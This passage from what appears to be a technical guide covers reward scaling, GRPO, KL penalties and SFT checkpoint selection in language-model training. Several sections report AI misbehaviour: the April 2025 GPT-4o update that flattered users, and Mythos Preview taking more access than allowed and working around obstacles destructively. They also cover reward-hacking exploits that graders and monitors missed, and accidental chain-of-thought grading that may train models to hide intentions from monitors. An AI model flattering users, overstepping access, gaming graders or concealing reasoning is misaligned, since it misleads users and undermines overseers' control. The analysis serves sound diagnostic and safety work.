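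The KL penalty helped when the judge graded outputs, but when the rule graded them, it made the smaller policy worse and hardly affected the larger one. This fits the covariate-shift explanation. The penalty keeps the policy close to the starting model, which helps a grader that is accurate only on familiar text. It does little for a rule that checks the final answer, and it limits how much the policy can improve.

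Some kinds of narrowing can still occur when the rule is correct. In a run training without a penalty on harder mathematics problems, accuracy on the easiest questions rose from 87.0 to 87.9 percent between steps 250 and 1,000, while accuracy on the hardest fell from 15.2 to 14.3 percent. With the gradient penalty, accuracy improved on both groups.

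## Reward scale, mixed rewards and what the grader sees

A policy can train badly even when the grader ranks every answer correctly, because the trainer uses the size of the scores as well as their order, and often adds them to rewards on other scales. The grader also judges only the text that another program sends it, which may include too little or too much of the rollout.

### Scores without a fixed zero or unit

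The Bradley-Terry loss does not fix the zero point of the scores, which could even differ between prompts because annotators compare answers to the same prompt. In theory, a gap of one point means odds of about 2.7 to 1 that annotators prefer the higher-scoring answer. In practice, the gaps also depend on the model and its training, and Huang and colleagues found that the gaps in their models did not match the annotators' choices well.

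Each size of reward model was trained with four random seeds on the same preference data. The four 2.8-billion-parameter models had almost the same validation accuracy, averaging 66.9 percent with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. But their mean scores varied widely, averaging 0.9 with a standard deviation of 2.4. The spread of scores within a model was 1.36 at this size and 1.91 at 6.9 billion parameters.

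Some training methods fix the scale of the reward. Liu and colleagues explain that a reward model trained to predict ratings directly takes on the rating scale, while one trained to classify answers as right or wrong outputs a probability between 0 and 1.

The unit matters because the trainer weighs the reward against the KL penalty. For any positive constant $c$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[c\,r\big]-\beta D_{\text{KL}}=c\left(\mathbb{E}\big[r\big]-\frac{\beta}{c}D_{\text{KL}}\right)$$

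The factor outside the brackets doesn't change which policy is best, so multiplying every reward by $c$ has the same effect on the best policy as dividing $\beta$ by $c$. That policy has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose two answers are equally likely under the reference policy and their scores differ by 0.2. With $\beta=0.1$, the best policy is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely to produce the better answer, so it produces that answer 88 percent of the time. If the scores are five times larger, the factor becomes $e^{10}$, about 22,000, and the worse answer practically disappears. Raising $\beta$ to 0.5 brings the better answer's share back to 88 percent.

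Changing the reward model can have this effect by accident. Huang and colleagues used a $\beta$ of 0.05. If the 6.9-billion-parameter model's scores were just a scaled-up version of the smaller model's, switching from the smaller model to the larger one would weaken the penalty as much as lowering $\beta$ to 0.036.

In GRPO, normalising the rewards within each group cancels the scale factor $c$ before the KL penalty, weighted by $\beta$, applies, so $c$ doesn't change the penalty's strength relative to the reward. A value of $\beta$ tuned for PPO therefore has a different effect in GRPO.

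### When the zero point matters

Adding the same constant to every answer's reward doesn't change the best policy, but the constant matters once some answers get their reward from another rule, such as the fixed −1 for answers that lack an EOS token.

This table shows a GRPO group with three finished answers and one unfinished one. The group is invented, but its finished answers score about the same as one of the SFT summaries mentioned earlier.

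| | Each finished answer | Unfinished answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reward on the original scale | −3.4 | −1 |
| Advantage | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Reward after adding 3.4 to the model's scores | 0 | −1 |
| Advantage | 0.5 | −1.5 |

On the original scale, the update makes stopping less likely. The reward model has ranked nothing wrongly, since it never scored the unfinished answer.

The usual remedy is to centre the scores. Huang and colleagues, for example, shifted them so that the human-written summaries averaged zero. Centring removes only the arbitrary level of the scores, so every difference between answers stays the same.

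However, one constant can't correct an offset that varies between prompts. The largest reward model scored the human-written summary of one Reddit post at −1.66 and that of another at 1.34. A policy that reproduced the first summary exactly would receive a lower reward than one that ran past the length limit. Before training, a developer can check that the constant for unfinished answers is below nearly all the scores of the starting policy's finished answers.

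### What whitening discards

Whitening subtracts the mean of a batch of numbers and divides by their standard deviation. This removes the unit, so the result no longer shows how large a gap was in absolute terms. GRPO does the same within each group. Scores of 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51 give the last answer an advantage of 1.5, the same as if it were the only correct answer of the four. If the gap of 0.01 is noise, it still affects the policy update as much as a real difference would.

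Whitening rewards doesn't necessarily make $\beta$ independent of the reward model's scale. In PPO, the reward at each token already includes the KL penalty, so whitening them divides the score and the penalty by the same number.

The optional reward normalisation in Huang and colleagues' pipeline divides by the standard deviation but adds the mean back. Their models wrote shorter summaries with it, and a GPT judge preferred those summaries less often. At equal lengths, the models did about equally well with and without it.

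The summaries were probably shorter because whitening changes the reward of every token. If a 50-token answer has a score of 2 at the last token and, ignoring the KL penalty, zero everywhere else, the mean is 0.04 and the standard deviation is 0.28. Whitening turns each zero into −0.10, so every extra token is penalised. With a score of −2, each zero would become 0.10, and extra tokens would be rewarded. The zero point of the reward model can therefore determine whether whitening favours short or long answers.

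### Adding rewards together

Developers usually combine several rewards as a weighted sum, $R=\sum_k w_k r_k$. The influence of each one depends on its weight and on how much it varies. If the rewards are uncorrelated and have standard deviations $\sigma_k$, the correlation between the first reward and the total is

$$\text{corr}(r_1,R)=\frac{w_1\sigma_1}{\sqrt{\sum_k w_k^2\sigma_k^2}}$$

Suppose a correctness probability has a standard deviation of 0.3 and an uncorrelated preference score has a standard deviation of 1.9. If the two are added with equal weights, the correlation between correctness and the total is only 0.16. A new reward can also weaken an old one when their scales match. Adding an uncorrelated signal with the same spread and weight lowers the old signal's correlation with the total from 1 to 0.71.

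Developers can put rewards on the same scale by whitening each one separately before adding them. But a reward that hardly varies, such as a format check that nearly every answer passes, then has as much influence as the others.

Normalising the total reward can also cancel the weights. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and correct formatting earns 0.2. On one question, all four answers are wrong, but three have the right format. The four rewards are 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0, and GRPO gives the badly formatted answer an advantage of −1.5. The developer meant formatting to count for a fifth as much as correctness, but on this question it counts as much as correctness would.

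Testing changes one at a time can miss their combined effect. In a hypothetical case, the main reward scores a frank answer 1.0 point above a flattering one, and two new signals favour the flattering answer by 0.6 and 0.5. The frank answer still leads when either signal is added alone, but trails by 0.1 when both are. In a GRPO group of just these two answers, the advantages are 0.71 and −0.71 however small the gap, so the 0.1 deficit completely reverses the update.

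### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI believes something similar happened to ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT-4o update that OpenAI began rolling out on 24 April 2025 and that reached all users the next day. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

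The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can favour agreeable replies, which probably strengthened the shift towards sycophancy. OpenAI had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

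The model passed its offline evaluations, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding, chat and personality. It also did well in A/B tests, in which a small share of users try the new model. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process, even though its behaviour guidelines discourage it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it because the users in the A/B tests seemed to like it, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

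The A/B test was a weak check on this change because its measures included thumbs ratings, the same kind of data as the new reward. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery could score well on both. The acceptance test for Mars Climate Orbiter's ground program had the same weakness, because its reference values contained the program's own unit error.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the behaviour was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night as a quick mitigation, and from Monday it restored the previous model over about 24 hours. It then committed to treating problems such as deception and poor personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results are good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to the release process, planned an optional early test phase for some launches, and promised to announce small updates along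 with their known limitations.

OpenAI's explanation is plausible but incomplete. The company wrote it no more than a week after the rollback began. It didn't publish the reward weights or a training run with one of the changes removed, so outsiders can't tell how much of the behaviour came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

### Rewards for finishing and rewards for behaving

Anthropic reported in an April 2026 risk update that, during early internal use, its model Claude Mythos Preview sometimes took more access than its task allowed or worked around obstacles destructively. Anthropic thinks this was mainly accidental generalisation, but says direct reward may have played a part, since similar actions had sometimes earned reward in training by exploiting flaws in the tasks.

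Anthropic added training tasks that tempt the model to behave this way and penalise it for doing so. These tasks don't reward completing the work. If they did, the model could earn that reward and avoid the penalty by misbehaving where the grader wouldn't notice. Leaving out the completion reward removes that incentive within these tasks, though other tasks still reward completion.

Before training, Anthropic also checks its tasks for mismatches between what the prompt asks for and what the grader rewards. These checks found many faulty tasks but missed some, and Anthropic has not measured how many of the faulty tasks they catch.

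### Extracting the answer

A rule-based checker for mathematics usually compares one short answer with the correct one, so other code must first extract that answer from the reply. A program that takes the last number in the text will extract 2 from "The answer is 12, which I checked in 2 ways". Exact comparison rejects "1/2" if the stored answer is "0.5", and "The capital is Paris." if the stored answer is "Paris".

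The last of these can make the policy worse at expressing correct answers. Suppose two of four replies to the France question are right, but only one is the single word "Paris". That reply gets a reward of 1 and an advantage of 1.5. The other correct reply, a full sentence, gets an advantage of −0.5, the same as the wrong answers, so the update makes it less likely too.

Parsing faults can also make learning the answer format look like improved problem solving. If a model solves 60 percent of its problems but the program can read only half of its correct answers, the average reward starts at 0.30. The model can double that by learning the expected format, without solving any more problems. Counting unreadable answers separately from wrong ones would reveal the difference, as would comparing the results with those from a more lenient extractor.

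A loose extractor causes the opposite error. If the code searches the whole reply for the right answer, a list of guesses that includes it will pass. A judge model that reads the whole reply is more flexible about format but can be swayed by tone. Anthropic tested its training monitor on realistic examples of such exploits. For about 90 percent of them, the monitor caught the exploit often enough to flag a severe problem. In one that it missed, a model stated a wrong answer so confidently that a grader model accepted it. The monitor also did not reliably catch models that completed only the graded part of a task.

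### Reasoning that reached the grader by mistake

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers can read it for signs that a model is cheating or hiding something, so some try to keep it away from the grader.

Reinforcement learning changes the reasoning even when the grader doesn't see it, because the reasoning tokens receive the same advantage as the rest of the rollout. If the grader sees only the answer, training favours reasoning that leads to good answers, however it reads. If the grader sees the reasoning too, the policy can also increase its reward by making the reasoning look better. For example, a model that writes out a plan to cheat on a coding test might learn to cheat without writing the plan down.

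In December 2025, Anthropic added a paragraph to the Claude Opus 4.5 system card clarifying that it had continued to avoid training on the chain of thought (Anthropic, 2025). It did not fully follow that practice with its next models. Anthropic reports that a technical error gave the reward code access to the reasoning in about 8 percent of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The error affected only office tasks, tasks that use a computer's graphical interface, and a small set of science and mathematics tasks. It also affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

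Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an earlier, separate error in Opus 4.6 that exposed the model's reasoning to graders in less than 0.01 percent of samples, mostly near the end of training. Graders had also seen Claude Opus 4's reasoning, apparently because Anthropic had not clearly decided whether to prevent this.

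In the same article, Redwood praised OpenAI for seemingly avoiding the problem. OpenAI then built a system to detect such exposure automatically and found cases in past training runs. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the affected grader scored 1.5 percent of the trajectories for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Redwood's earlier praise suggests that this fault is hard to detect from a model's behaviour alone.

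These percentages measure how many episodes were exposed, not how strongly training acted on the reasoning. Passing the reasoning to a unit test does no harm if the test's result doesn't depend on it. In Anthropic's case, the affected graders included some preference models, whose scores could have depended on the reasoning.

### What the laboratories concluded about harm

Anthropic says it does not know whether the error significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning, but it considers it plausible that the error had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets. SHADE-Arena tests whether a model can carry out a secret side task without a monitor noticing. On transcripts with long reasoning, Mythos Preview succeeded 3.8 percent of the time, compared with about 0 percent for earlier models. Mythos Preview is also more capable in general, so this result doesn't show that the error caused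 the increase.

In another test, replacing its reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase did not reduce the model's performance. This is evidence against a hidden code in the wording, but it can't show whether the model leaves things out of its reasoning.

OpenAI concluded that exposing the reasoning to the grader was unlikely to have had substantial effects. Redwood Research mostly agrees and sets out the evidence. The grader's scores hardly changed when it could see the reasoning, and OpenAI's measure of how well a monitor can use the reasoning stayed fairly constant over the affected stages. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, but not GPT-5.4 Thinking, and found no effect on that measure. In separate experiments, OpenAI deliberately graded the reasoning and found no change in the aspects it examined. All but one of these experiments exposed more samples than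 the training of any released model had.

Redwood's main objection is that average measures could fail to detect the loss of rare but important statements. Suppose the policy mentions a harmful goal in 0.1 percent of the affected trajectories, and the grader lowers the score only for those trajectories. That is about one trajectory in 67,000 overall (the review's own figure is ten times too high). The average score and a general measure of how readable the reasoning is would barely change, but the policy might still learn to stop mentioning the goal. OpenAI's staff told Redwood that they thought this was unlikely but could not share their reasons.

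The comparison of graders is also too coarse to exclude a small effect. Two graders that can't see the reasoning might disagree 3 percent of the time because of slight differences in their prompts, which would hide a 1 percent effect from seeing the reasoning. An effect of that size could matter over a very large training run, and OpenAI does not disclose how large the run was. Redwood estimates a roughly 3 percent chance that the exposure suppressed mentions of harmful goals or other concerning things.

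Both companies fine-tune new models on outputs from earlier ones, so a habit of leaving things out can pass to the next model through the SFT data. Training on visible answers can also affect how a model reasons. Redwood Research suspects that such indirect pressure has influenced Anthropic's models more than the accidental exposures did.

### Testing the grader's input

Reading exactly what the grader receives is a simple way to find this kind of exposure. Redwood suggests checking 100 random samples. The table shows how likely such a check is to include at least one exposed sample, assuming the samples represent the whole run.

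| Case | Share exposed | Chance of finding it in 100 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 8 percent | Over 99.9 percent |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5 percent | 78 percent |
| Earlier error in Opus 4.6 | Under 0.01 percent | Under 1 percent |

The person reading the grader's input also has to know that it shouldn't contain reasoning. Redwood guesses, from outside Anthropic, that noticing the larger Anthropic error would have taken a few hours of work, and that a fairly reliable process for catching faulty tasks before training would have taken a couple of weeks.

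To detect rarer faults, Redwood proposes changing only the reasoning in a rollout and checking whether the reward changes. A program can run this test on every type of task, including those that make up a tiny share of training. If the grader is a model whose scores vary from run to run, the program has to repeat the comparison to separate a real effect from noise.

The same method can test answer extraction. A developer can rewrite a correct reply in several formats and check that the reward stays the same, then replace the answer with a wrong one and check that the reward falls.

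## Choosing the fine-tuned checkpoint that reinforcement learning starts from

If every answer in a group earns the same reward, the policy learns nothing from that group, even with a faultless grader. How often this happens at first depends on the SFT checkpoint, which generates the first answers. Developers tend to pick the checkpoint with the highest benchmark score. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are often run by separate teams, each with its own targets. A fine-tuning team can therefore hand over a model that scores well but has little room to improve.

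### How often a group gives no signal

Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and the policy answers a question correctly with probability $p$. In a group of $G$ independent samples, all the rewards agree with probability

$$P(\text{no signal})=p^G+(1-p)^G$$

The reward then contributes nothing to the update, though a KL penalty in the loss can still move the weights. For groups of eight:

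| Success probability | All eight wrong | All eight right | No signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| 0.05 | 66.3% | about 0 | 66.3% |
| 0.99 | about 0 | 92.3% | 92.3% |

At a success rate of 0.99, empty groups, whose samples all receive the same reward, mostly waste computing time, because the policy has little left to learn. They matter more at 0.05, where the policy still has nearly everything to learn and two groups in three are empty. Doubling the group size to 16 samples lowers that share to 44 percent but doubles the sampling compute. If the policy never succeeds, no group size helps. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, warns that such a run looks identical to a slow start.

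The effective success rate is also zero if the policy solves the problem but writes the answer where the grader can't find it. Reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily fix this. In *ACLArena* (2026), training on search tasks without prior fine-tuning reduced the share of validly formatted answers and increased the share of truncated ones.

Average accuracy can hide the problem. Suppose one checkpoint always solves 40 percent of the questions and never solves the rest, while another has a 30 percent chance of solving each question. The first has higher average accuracy, but none of its groups gives a signal, whereas 94 percent of the second one's groups of eight do. Pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is right, separates them. At $k=64$ the first checkpoint still scores 40 percent and the second scores almost 100.

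### High scores that misled

Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Mistral NeMo 12B and Qwen3 4B on mathematics solutions written by stronger models. They varied the number of examples, their length and the number of epochs, then trained the resulting checkpoints with GRPO and averaged accuracy over seven benchmarks. The project took more than a million GPU-hours.

Reinforcement learning often changed how fine-tuned checkpoints ranked. In one comparison on MATH-500, a standard set of math problems, Llama checkpoints that saw varied examples only once scored 5 points lower after fine-tuning than checkpoints that saw fewer examples repeatedly, but 5.9 points higher after reinforcement learning. Mistral's fine-tuning score kept rising for four epochs, while its score after reinforcement learning stopped improving beyond two epochs of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on only the shortest solutions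 raised accuracy quickly but led to a significantly lower final score, probably because short solutions resemble what the model already writes. Fine-tuning also raised Qwen3's score substantially, yet after reinforcement learning several fine-tuned versions scored lower than the base model trained with reinforcement learning alone.

Some repetition did pay. Two epochs on half the examples usually beat one epoch on all of them, both before and after reinforcement learning.

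Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a more drastic reversal in *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*. They taught a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to run Python code while solving mathematics problems, then started reinforcement learning from the checkpoints at epochs 1, 8 and 16 of fine-tuning. The runs from epochs 1 and 16 collapsed, even though the epoch 16 checkpoint solved more problems on the first try than the epoch 8 checkpoint. After one epoch, the model called the tool often but with little benefit. Cheng and colleagues attribute the collapse from epoch 16 to overfitting to the teacher's habits. The token probabilities computed by the sampler and the trainer also differed about five times as much at epoch 16, and such a mismatch can destabilise a run by itself.

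A change to the fine-tuning data may make reinforcement learning more effective without raising the starting checkpoint's score. In *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection describes rewriting the reasoning in its fine-tuning conversations to be more concise and less formulaic. The new checkpoint started with the same conversation quality rating as the old one but improved much faster under an identical reinforcement learning recipe.

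The most extreme result comes from Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*. They inserted errors into the worked solutions to GSM8K problems and fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B on 361 versions of the data. The table shows the percentage of problems for which the model got at least one of two answers right.

| Fine-tuning data | After fine-tuning | After GRPO |
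|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions | 43.6 | 60.7 |
| Every solution corrupted (average) | 13.8 | about 60 |
| Eight three-line examples with wrong sums | not given | 69.3 |
| None | not applicable | 35.0 |

Misra and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning supplies the form of an answer and reinforcement learning supplies the reasoning. The form clearly mattered, partly because their grader accepted only an exact answer pattern. But eight examples with correct sums led to just 60.9 percent, and wrong sums are unlikely to teach better than correct ones, so much of that 8-point gap is probably variation between runs. They also report almost no correlation between accuracy before and after GRPO, but there was hardly any difference in final accuracy to predict, since no corrupted version finished more than 1.8 points below the correct one. The experiment covers one small model and one easy dataset.

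### How fine-tuning narrows the answers

Fine-tuning data usually contains one solution per prompt, and each epoch makes that solution more likely at the expense of others that might also be right. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, confirmed across several models that fine-tuning narrows the range of outputs. They attributed this to the model neglecting patterns that are rare in the fine-tuning data and forgetting some of its earlier knowledge.

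*PriFT* (2026) reports that DFT, which reweights the fine-tuning loss as training proceeds, produced a better checkpoint than ordinary fine-tuning, but that this checkpoint gained less from reinforcement learning, especially on pass@16. The likely reason is that DFT concentrates probability on fewer lines of reasoning.

Several newer methods are designed to preserve variety in the model's answers. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) constrains the fine-tuning updates. *SED-SFT* (2026) rewards variety only at tokens where several continuations are reasonable. After "2 + 2 =", for example, only one token is right, so encouraging alternatives would only add mistakes. Both papers report better results after reinforcement learning, though each is testing its own method. Variety also helps only if some answers are right, because a group of eight wrong answers provides no training signal even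 if they all differ.

### Demonstrations the policy cannot reproduce

Developers often take demonstrations from a stronger model, which may solve problems in ways the student can't reproduce. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) reports that models of up to three billion parameters don't consistently benefit from long reasoning or from large teachers. These models did better when trained on a mixture of long and short solutions.

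A teacher's accuracy is a poor guide to how well it suits a student. Cheng and colleagues compared two teachers that both scored 99.2 percent on a 2025 mathematics competition. One wrote short snippets of code that built on earlier results, and the other wrote long, self-contained programs. A four-billion-parameter student of the first teacher was more accurate than the second teacher's student. It made about 29 tool calls and used about 37,000 tokens per answer, compared with about one call and 68,000 tokens for the other student.

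Demonstrations can also depend on a tool the policy won't always have. After a student was fine-tuned only on solutions that used code, its accuracy without the tool fell from 54.3 to 34.1 percent on a set of hard problems, and 44 percent of its answers were cut off. It still wrote programs and made up their output. Adding text-only solutions to the data brought accuracy back up to 49.0 percent.

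*Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) finds that the advantages of strong teachers, including a larger supply of usable solutions, can still outweigh the mismatch. It recommends first checking that the student performs better after fine-tuning than before. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) proposes a more specific test, which shows the student part of a teacher's correct solution and measures how often the student completes it correctly. A student that fails even when shown most of the solution is unlikely to find such solutions by sampling.

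### Whether safety behaviour survives

A developer may choose a checkpoint for how reliably it refuses harmful requests, and later training can change that. Reflection models the change with an equation borrowed from population genetics. If a share $\pi$ of the answers show some behaviour, its log-odds $L=\ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$ change at the rate

$$\frac{dL}{dt}\approx 2\kappa\eta\,g\,\pi(1-\pi)$$

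Here $\kappa\eta$ is a constant of the training recipe. The advantage $g$ is how much higher answers with the behaviour score than the others in the group, measured in standard deviations within the group. If compliance scores higher than refusal, $g$ is negative for refusals and they become rarer. If both score the same, refusals stay as common as they were after fine-tuning. Reflection fitted the constant on one run, and the equation then predicted from measurements at step 0 whether unwanted behaviours would grow or shrink under different rewards.

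Much of the evidence follows this pattern. A mathematics checker does not score refusals, and *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) finds that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards barely changed models' harmfulness, while fine-tuning increased it. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026), the same kind of reinforcement learning shifted measures of alignment by only 1.5 points on average. Preference data, however, can favour compliance. *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* finds that safety-related values in Olmo 3 7B rose during SFT and fell during DPO. The fall was mostly because the model refused less. Ai2, Olmo's developer, also describes preference training that made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests.

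Safety training can persist or erode during later optimisation. In *Safety Training Persists Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) trained agents with DPO for safety and then for helpfulness, and the safety training persisted. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (2025) reports erosion after training on search tasks. An ordinary refusal test would have missed this erosion, because the trained models still refused most harmful requests. But a small prompt that triggered a search led them to issue a series of harmful queries, more so than the models they started from.

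In *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026), Google DeepMind tested the combined effect of all training after SFT. The researchers applied only SFT to the pretrained versions of two Gemini models and compared them with the production versions. The scores for unsafe answers, excessive refusals, alignment dilemmas and cheating on a coding task were very similar. The researchers don't extend this finding to other model families, but it is good evidence that later training doesn't inevitably erode safety properties by a large amount.

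### Where stronger fine-tuning helped

A high fine-tuning score is still usually a good sign. Even in Kang and colleagues' experiments, checkpoints that scored higher after fine-tuning tended to score higher after reinforcement learning, and giving Mistral more examples improved both scores. Fine-tuning Qwen3 on the longest solutions, alone or mixed with the shortest, improved its final result.

*Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) provides a more direct counterexample. Its method preserves part of the structure of the pretrained weights. It produced better checkpoints, which still had the highest average accuracy after reinforcement learning on Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen2.5 models. On unfamiliar benchmarks, a competing method often gained more during reinforcement learning but didn't catch up. A checkpoint's accuracy seems most likely to mislead when it comes from training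 on repeated or easier examples.

### What to measure before a long run

Kang and colleagues tested two measures that might be better predictors than accuracy. One is the loss on held-out solutions from the fine-tuning dataset, which rises when the model overfits. The other is pass@64. The table gives each measure's rank correlation with the score after reinforcement learning, where 1 means the measure put the checkpoints in exactly the right order.

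| What varied between checkpoints | Accuracy | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama: amount of data and epochs | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Mistral: amount of data and epochs | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Llama: choice of examples | 0.69 | not comparable | 0.94 |
| Mistral: choice of examples | 0.70 | not comparable | 0.98 |

The held-out loss is useful for comparing checkpoints only when they were trained on the same data, because some datasets are harder to predict than others. Each row covers just 10 to 17 checkpoints, and the table leaves out Qwen3, for which accuracy was least informative.

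Estimating pass@k doesn't require repeated batches of $k$ answers. If $c$ of $n$ sampled answers to a question are right, the estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

If two of eight answers are right, for instance, pass@4 is $1-15/70$, or 0.79. Kang and colleagues drew 256 answers per question, which takes a lot of compute when answers are long.

Over 318 runs, Reflection's predictions based on the spread of rewards within each group at step 0 had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains in reward, compared with 0.46 for pass@k alone. The two findings are compatible because pass@k estimates how far the reward can rise, while the spread determines how fast it starts rising. That initial speed probably matters more in short runs, like many of Reflection's.

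The simplest measurement is the share of groups with mixed rewards. In *Beyond SFT-to-RL*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared an SFT checkpoint of Qwen3-VL, a model that also reads images, with the same checkpoint after an extra stage of training on its own answers. The pass rate rose only from 39.7 to 40.6 percent, but the share of mixed groups rose from 64.1 to 75.4 percent. After GRPO, the four-billion-parameter version averaged 61.8 percent on benchmarks without the extra stage and 66.2 percent with it. However, the researchers chose the training questions by the later checkpoint's pass rate, which may have favoured that checkpoint.

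All these measurements should use the planned run's prompts, template, temperature, length limit and grader. The same samples then show how many answers the grader can parse and how many are cut off. A short trial of reinforcement learning is a weaker guide to the best checkpoint, because the checkpoint that improves fastest at first may not finish highest.

If the answers in too many groups all earn the same reward, changing the questions may be easier than changing the checkpoint. Reflection wanted its model to admit when it didn't know a fact, which the model rarely did. It first added examples of such admissions to the fine-tuning data. Then it sampled 16 answers to each candidate question, discarded the questions on which every answer earned the same reward, and chose equal numbers of the remaining questions from each of five difficulty levels.

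## Out-of-date reference policies and the KL penalty

The SFT checkpoint usually serves as both the starting policy for reinforcement learning and the frozen reference policy from which the KL penalty measures drift. The trainer uses the reference only to compute log-probabilities, not to generate answers. If the reference is the wrong model, or an old one that the policy has since moved far from, training still runs normally but moves towards a different policy from the one its developers intended.

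### Where the penalty stops the policy

For a single prompt, the objective is the average reward minus the penalty:

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The best policy has the same form as in the discussion of reward scale, now with a constant $Z$ that makes the probabilities add up to 1:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

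To see why no other policy does better, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives $r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+\beta\log Z$. Put this into $J$ and the reference cancels:

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence is zero when $\pi=\pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimum.

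Suppose the reference policy gives two answers equal probability, the better one has a reward of 1, the other has a reward of 0, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The odds of the better answer become $e^{2}$, or about 7.4 to 1, which is a probability of 0.88. If the policy always wrote the better answer, the average reward would rise from 0.88 to 1, but the penalty would rise from 0.16 to 0.35. The total would fall from 0.72 to 0.65, so more training can't raise the probability of the better answer above 0.88.

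A reference reset copies the trained policy into the reference so that the policy can move further. In the example, the second round multiplies odds of 7.4 to 1 by another 7.4. That makes them about 55 to 1, a probability of 0.98. After $k$ rounds,

$$\pi_k(y)\ \propto\ \pi_{k-1}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{k\,r(y)/\beta}$$

A single round with a penalty strength of $\beta/k$, measured from the original model, would reach this same policy. For example, two rounds at 0.5 reach the same policy as one round at 0.25, provided that each round reaches its optimum.

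### A reference that is not the starting policy

The formula also covers behaviour that the reward ignores. If two answers score the same, their relative odds under $\pi^*$ are the same as under the reference. This normally protects what the model learned in fine-tuning, but with the wrong reference it undoes that learning.

Suppose a team starts reinforcement learning from an SFT checkpoint that refuses 99 percent of harmful requests, but the configuration file still sets the base model, which refuses 20 percent, as the reference. Some training prompts are harmful, and the grader scores only writing quality, so it rates refusals and compliant answers equally. The optimum on those prompts is then the base model's behaviour, so the KL penalty pulls the refusal rate down from 99 percent towards 20 percent, even though complying earns no extra reward.

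This fault is visible at the first step, when the divergence should be zero. In the example, the divergence would be about 1.5 per harmful request, counting only whether the model refuses or complies. A team that first checks the curve after a few hundred updates could mistake the same value for ordinary drift.

Restarting an interrupted run can cause the opposite fault. If the script loads the latest checkpoint as both policy and reference, it resets the reference unintentionally. The KL divergence then starts at zero, as it should in a new run, so the only sign of the fault is a sudden drop in the KL curve at the restart.

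The reference also has to score the policy's tokens in the same context the policy saw. If the reference's prompts use a different template, the measured divergence is above zero even when the two models have identical weights, and the penalty pulls the policy towards the reference's behaviour under the wrong template. That behaviour can be less safe, since the models that Budathoki and colleagues tested complied with more harmful requests when the role markers were missing.

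Some teams may load the reference at lower numerical precision to save memory. Rounding then shifts each log-probability slightly up or down. This mostly adds noise, so it is probably the mildest of these faults.

### DPO and preference data from other models

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) builds the same formula into its loss. The reward is $\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$ plus a constant for the prompt, and the constant cancels in the difference between two answers. Putting that difference into the Bradley-Terry model, with the policy under training in place of $\pi^*$, gives

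$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\log\sigma\big(h_\theta(y_c)-h_\theta(y_r)\big),\qquad h_\theta(y)=\beta\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

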